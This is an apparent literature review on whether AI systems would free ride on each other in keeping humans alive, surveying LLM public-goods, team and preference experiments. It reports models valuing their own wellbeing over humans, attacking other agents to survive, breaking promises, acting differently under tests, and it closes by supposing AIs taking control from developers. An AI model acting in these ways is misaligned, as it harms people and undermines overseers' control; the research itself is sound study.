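Growth in the number of donors has two opposing effects on how much of a government contribution they offset by giving less. Suppose the government adds a dollar and each donor in turn cancels a tenth of whatever increase remains. Ten donors would leave 35 cents of the dollar, and a hundred would leave almost nothing. But more donors also provide more of the good, so each additional unit matters less to any one of them. If its value falls fast enough, only the warm glow still affects how much they give, and they stop reacting to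 others' gifts. Ribar and Wilhelm show that this second effect is the stronger one under fairly ordinary assumptions about preferences.

A handful of AIs would be more like the small groups in the laboratory, where contributors respond to each other. A million AIs that get a warm glow from helping might behave more like charitable donors, and most of them could contribute even if a dominant AI already provided a lot. That would weaken the claim that only the dominant AI contributes. But donors who don't cut their gifts when others give more may also not raise them when others give less. If so, humans would receive help from many AIs but would still lose most of it if the dominant one became indifferent.

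Chung's explanation doesn't need a warm glow. People care about many causes but have different favourites, such as animal rights or good journalism, and those who give only to their favourite can't free ride on people who give only to another. In Chung's simplest example, two people want the same two public goods, but each needs twice as much of one as of the other, and they differ over which. Each pays for the one they need more of. At the resulting amounts, the person who isn't paying for a good would gain nothing from more of it, so neither is free riding on the other, and together they provide the best possible amount of both goods.

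Chung calls this result extreme and extends the idea to large societies. If the variety of causes grows with the population, a substantial share of people keep giving. But if each cause is the favourite of many people, they free ride on one another, and individual gifts shrink towards nothing.

This variety is a problem if AIs want to preserve different versions of humanity. Counting contributors would then make humans look well supported, even if only the dominant AI was supporting the people now alive. If that AI lost interest, those people could die while every other project continued.

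## Experiments with language models and AI agents

Researchers can also test AI systems directly. They mostly use language models, which developers train on large amounts of text, and agents, which are language models that can run programs or send messages. The researcher usually describes a game in writing and asks the model for its move. The game's tokens are only numbers in a prompt, so a model that gives away 15 tokens loses nothing it could have used elsewhere.

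### Free riding in public goods games

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents running on the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round. The game multiplied all gifts by 1.6 and divided the result equally, so an agent in a group of seven got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it gave. Agents could also join an account whose members could reward or fine one another.

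| Model | Average gift out of 20 | Free riders (gave 5 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows are for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They all gave less than the conventional models. But o3-mini gave more on average when it reasoned more, so the results don't show that reasoning by itself makes a model free ride. People in a similar experiment gave 18.3 tokens on average.

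The conventional models also kept giving without much punishment. They gave at most one fine for every two rewards, whereas people gave 1.66 fines for every reward. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that reasoning made models less cooperative and less willing to punish others. It also found that a reasoning model could lower cooperation in a group whose other members did not reason explicitly.

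Those models are now old. Affonso (2026) ran a wider test, with 25 models from seven developers, in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bob and Sally's game, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. The developer's identity predicted cooperation better than the model's size, generation or ability to reason. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent.

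Behavior in the last round of these games may be a better guide to how a dominant AI would act than average behavior, because nobody can retaliate after the last round. An AI that no other could punish would always be in a similar position. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time for the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth.

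Training can change these habits quickly. *Avalon-M1* (2026) followed a model as its developers trained it with rewards for a group's joint results. After 100 training steps, the model gave 81 percent of its tokens in a public goods game, but after 150 steps it gave only 31 percent. Its giving later recovered to about half. When players could punish each other, it gave 94 to 97 percent throughout.

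Competition among AIs might also favour the less generous ones. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for users who wanted either selfish or public-spirited behaviour. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever had earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone did badly. One reason is that contributors in their public goods game got back half of each unit they gave in a group of four but only 3 percent in a group of 64.

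*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that a prompt stating a group target and a number of rounds strongly suggests an equal split. Some models may therefore look generous only because they calculated an equal share, which does not show how they would act when no fair share is obvious.

### Unequal wealth and unequal power

The central case of this theory is a group in which one member would gain by contributing alone and the others would not. Reuben and Riedl studied such groups with people, but no published experiment appears to have done so with language models.

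A few experiments have made the players unequal in other ways. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave three agents running on GPT-4o-mini $20, $50 and $80. The agents contributed about 35, 42 and 44 percent of their money, or roughly $7, $21 and $35. The richest agent made 56 percent of the contributions, only slightly more than its 53 percent share of the money, so the others hardly relied on it to contribute in their place. Each dollar contributed returned only 53 cents to its giver, so even the richest agent lost money by contributing. The agents had human names and biographies because the experiment was meant to imitate people, and there were only a handful of runs.

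*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) varies both starting wealth and what each player's earnings are worth, but the model's partner follows a script. Such a design can show how a model reacts to inequality, but not whether two models would each rely on the other to contribute.

*Coopshift* (2026) uses a three-player volunteer's dilemma. For example, a volunteer gets 2.5 and the others get 4, but if nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing. All three players have the same stake, so the game can't show whether the player that cares most is the one that volunteers.

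In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models made public promises before they acted. Lying rates in the volunteer's dilemma were 35 to 41 percent, with no clear trend as groups grew from three agents to ten. If other AIs held back because one had promised to keep humans alive, humans could die if it broke that promise.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested the power to overrule others more directly. Four agents running on the same model drew money from a shared pool of $120. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to the original $120, but the pool vanished if less than $12 remained. In the equal version, no agent could take more than $30 per round. In another, one agent was a "king" that saw what the others had taken and could then take any amount of what remained.

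| Model | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds, without a king | With a king |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% |

Across the eleven models Borah tested, the more the dominant agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed, with a correlation of −0.86. Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource.

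This fits the claim about the most powerful AI if "most powerful" means able to overrule the others. The rules let a greedy king destroy the pool and gave the other agents no way to protect it. The experiment found that most of these models did destroy it, although nearly all of them had preserved it as equals. But a king only had to restrain itself, whereas an AI might have to spend resources to keep humans alive. In one version of the experiment with people that Borah copied, players paid into a shared fund. Trying that version on AI models would test the claim better.

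### Teams that leave a problem to each other

An AI might leave helping humans to others even if it gained nothing by doing so. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same model and worked towards the same goals. A team had one manager and eight programmers, who each built one part of the software.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were instructed to make it catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Among the 100 test patients, treating 27 of the 28 who had sepsis at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445.

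Teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's ability was therefore a poor predictor of how its teams would behave.

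The study attributes much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to deal with something that each would have dealt with alone. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it harmed patients or try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84 percent of an average gap of 24 points on the sepsis task, but they explained the gap on the news task less well.

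Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, raised the sepsis score by about 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a written statement of the safety goals brought the gain to 32 points. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help.

The agents had the same goals and gained nothing by leaving the program unsafe, so they were not free riding in the economic sense, and the theory of voluntary contributions does not predict their failure. A group of AIs that all wanted humans to live might fail in the same way. The safety lead ran on the same model as the other agents, so the team's improvement came from one member knowing that the job was its own, not from that member caring more to begin with. But AIs without a common manager would first have to agree on whom to appoint.

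*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose goals differed because each worked for a different person. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the work completed as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Model | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages | One agent each, no messages |
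|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

As teams of agents that could message each other grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66 to 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Adding a team lead improved results at every team size. Leads told to put the most valuable jobs first helped teams of 4 and 8 outperform the single agent.

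Instructions could have the same effect. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, each patient's agent had to get an urgent appointment and rebook whoever lost theirs. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for a single agent acting for everyone. The teams succeeded 95.3 percent of the time after researchers told their agents to insist on a same-day visit and finish booking before ending the call.

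Separate agents thus did worst, a single agent did better, and well-coordinated agents sometimes did best. Forethought's algebra produced the same ranking, but the cause there was free riding, whereas agents in the clinic often failed to act on what they knew. When patients' information arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had every relevant fact in 80 percent of the cases that the Opus 5 teams missed.

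### How models weigh people against themselves

A team of agents made choices about hospital patients that show some regard for human life, but the agents were following instructions to protect it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values that nobody had asked the models to hold. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each state a score, chosen so that the scores together best explained the choices.

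Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest made circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1 percent of the time. Some of the models' preferences were troubling, such as GPT-4o's ranking of its own wellbeing above that of many humans. More consistent preferences aren't necessarily kinder, so the trend doesn't show whether stronger models care more or less about people.

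*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) includes a public goods game in which the payoff-maximising choice is morally wrong, for instance because contributions fund the protection of users. According to Long and Teplica's summary in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), no model behaved morally throughout. GPT-4o-mini did so most often and Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, least often, so here too greater ability did not bring more concern.

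A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly affect whether an AI agent attacks another when its survival is at stake. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put two agents in a simulated world where they were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in five of six trials (83.3 percent), but in only one of six (16.7 percent) when the prompt called the situation a game. With so few trials, these percentages are rough. GPT-4.1 never attacked either way. The potential victims were other AI agents, and a model might treat humans differently.

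None of these experiments measures a care weight, since a model whose answers favor a world with humans might still spend nothing on them. To measure one, researchers would have to give an AI resources it could use for its own ends and let it spend some of them on people. They would also have to vary how much other AIs had already spent on people if they wanted to measure free riding.

Even that experiment would be weak evidence of how an AI with far more resources would behave. Suppose an AI with 100 units gives 1 to humans. Either logarithmic or linear preferences could explain that gift, but with a trillion units, the AI would give 10 billion if its preferences were logarithmic and still only 1 if they were linear.

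A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test, or give answers it expects researchers to approve of. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tries to avoid this by asking for two explanations of each choice, one for users to see and one containing the model's "true inner thoughts". But the model writes both in answer to the same prompt, so the private one may be no more sincere. Developers will also keep training new models, and levels of cooperation have changed sharply from one generation to the next, so there is little reason to assume that a much more powerful system would inherit the preferences of today's models.

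### When copies count as one actor

A developer can run many copies of one model. Whether they form one dominant AI or many small ones depends partly on each copy's goals.

Suppose a hundred copies divide 900 units equally and each has a care weight of 0.01. If each copy values only its own projects and human survival, they together provide 0.09 units, as in the earlier example. But the copies might all value the same projects, no matter which copy carries them out. Writing X for everything they spend on those projects, each copy then wants to maximise

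0.99 ln X + 0.01 ln G, where X + G = 900.

Every copy wants G to be 9, the amount a single AI with 900 units would provide. A copy that gives less to humans only leaves more for projects that all the other copies value equally, so it has no reason to free ride. The difference between 0.09 and 9 comes entirely from whether a copy's goals refer to itself.

Copies with identical goals still have to decide which of them does what. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to distribute their requests well to complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 6 jobs on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent received a different number and 5.12 when all nine received the same one. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice, and different numbers give them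 a way to divide the work. If human survival needed exactly one copy to act, identical copies might all act or all wait unless something distinguished them.

Present models don't consistently treat copies of themselves as partners either. Long and Teplica falsely told models that their opponent in a public goods game was the same model. When both players were told to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o gave about 2.3 fewer points out of 10 than when it faced "another AI agent". When both were told to maximise their own points, it gave about 3 more. Rewording the prompts shrank most of these differences to less than one point.

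Loyalty among copies seems equally unreliable. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested whether models protect the welfare of other models during simulated research. Only Claude favoured models from its own family. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that agents on all 15 models favoured their own group when dividing points, even when every group started equally rich. After changing groups, agents on 14 of the 15 models favoured the new group's label. If loyalties shift this easily, copies of one model working for rival owners might become separate actors.

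It therefore makes sense to count copies of one model as one actor only if they pursue the same outcomes and have a working way to make joint decisions. The teams in the sepsis experiment nearly met the first condition but did not meet the second until someone named a safety lead.

### How unequal AI developers are

Affonso's results suggest that a model's tendency to cooperate depends mainly on who trained it. If the same is true of its values, the number of independent chances that some AI will care about humans may be closer to the number of developers than to the number of copies. The 25 models in that study came from seven companies.

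Computing power is a common measure of inequality among those who build AI. In 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, in which the United States had roughly 75 percent of the total performance and China 15 percent. The dataset was incomplete and the shares are for countries, so they are evidence that computing power is concentrated but don't measure how much any one developer controls. The figures are also old for this field, because the performance of the leading systems had been doubling about every nine months.

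Even a precise and current figure would be only a rough guide to how power will be distributed among AI systems. Developers rent computing power from other companies, and anyone can run a published model. A company with half of all chips might use them for several models with different values, or for one model whose copies don't act together. If AIs took control from their developers, what each AI ended up owning would depend on how the takeover went. An AI from a small company could end up with more than the others if it acted first.
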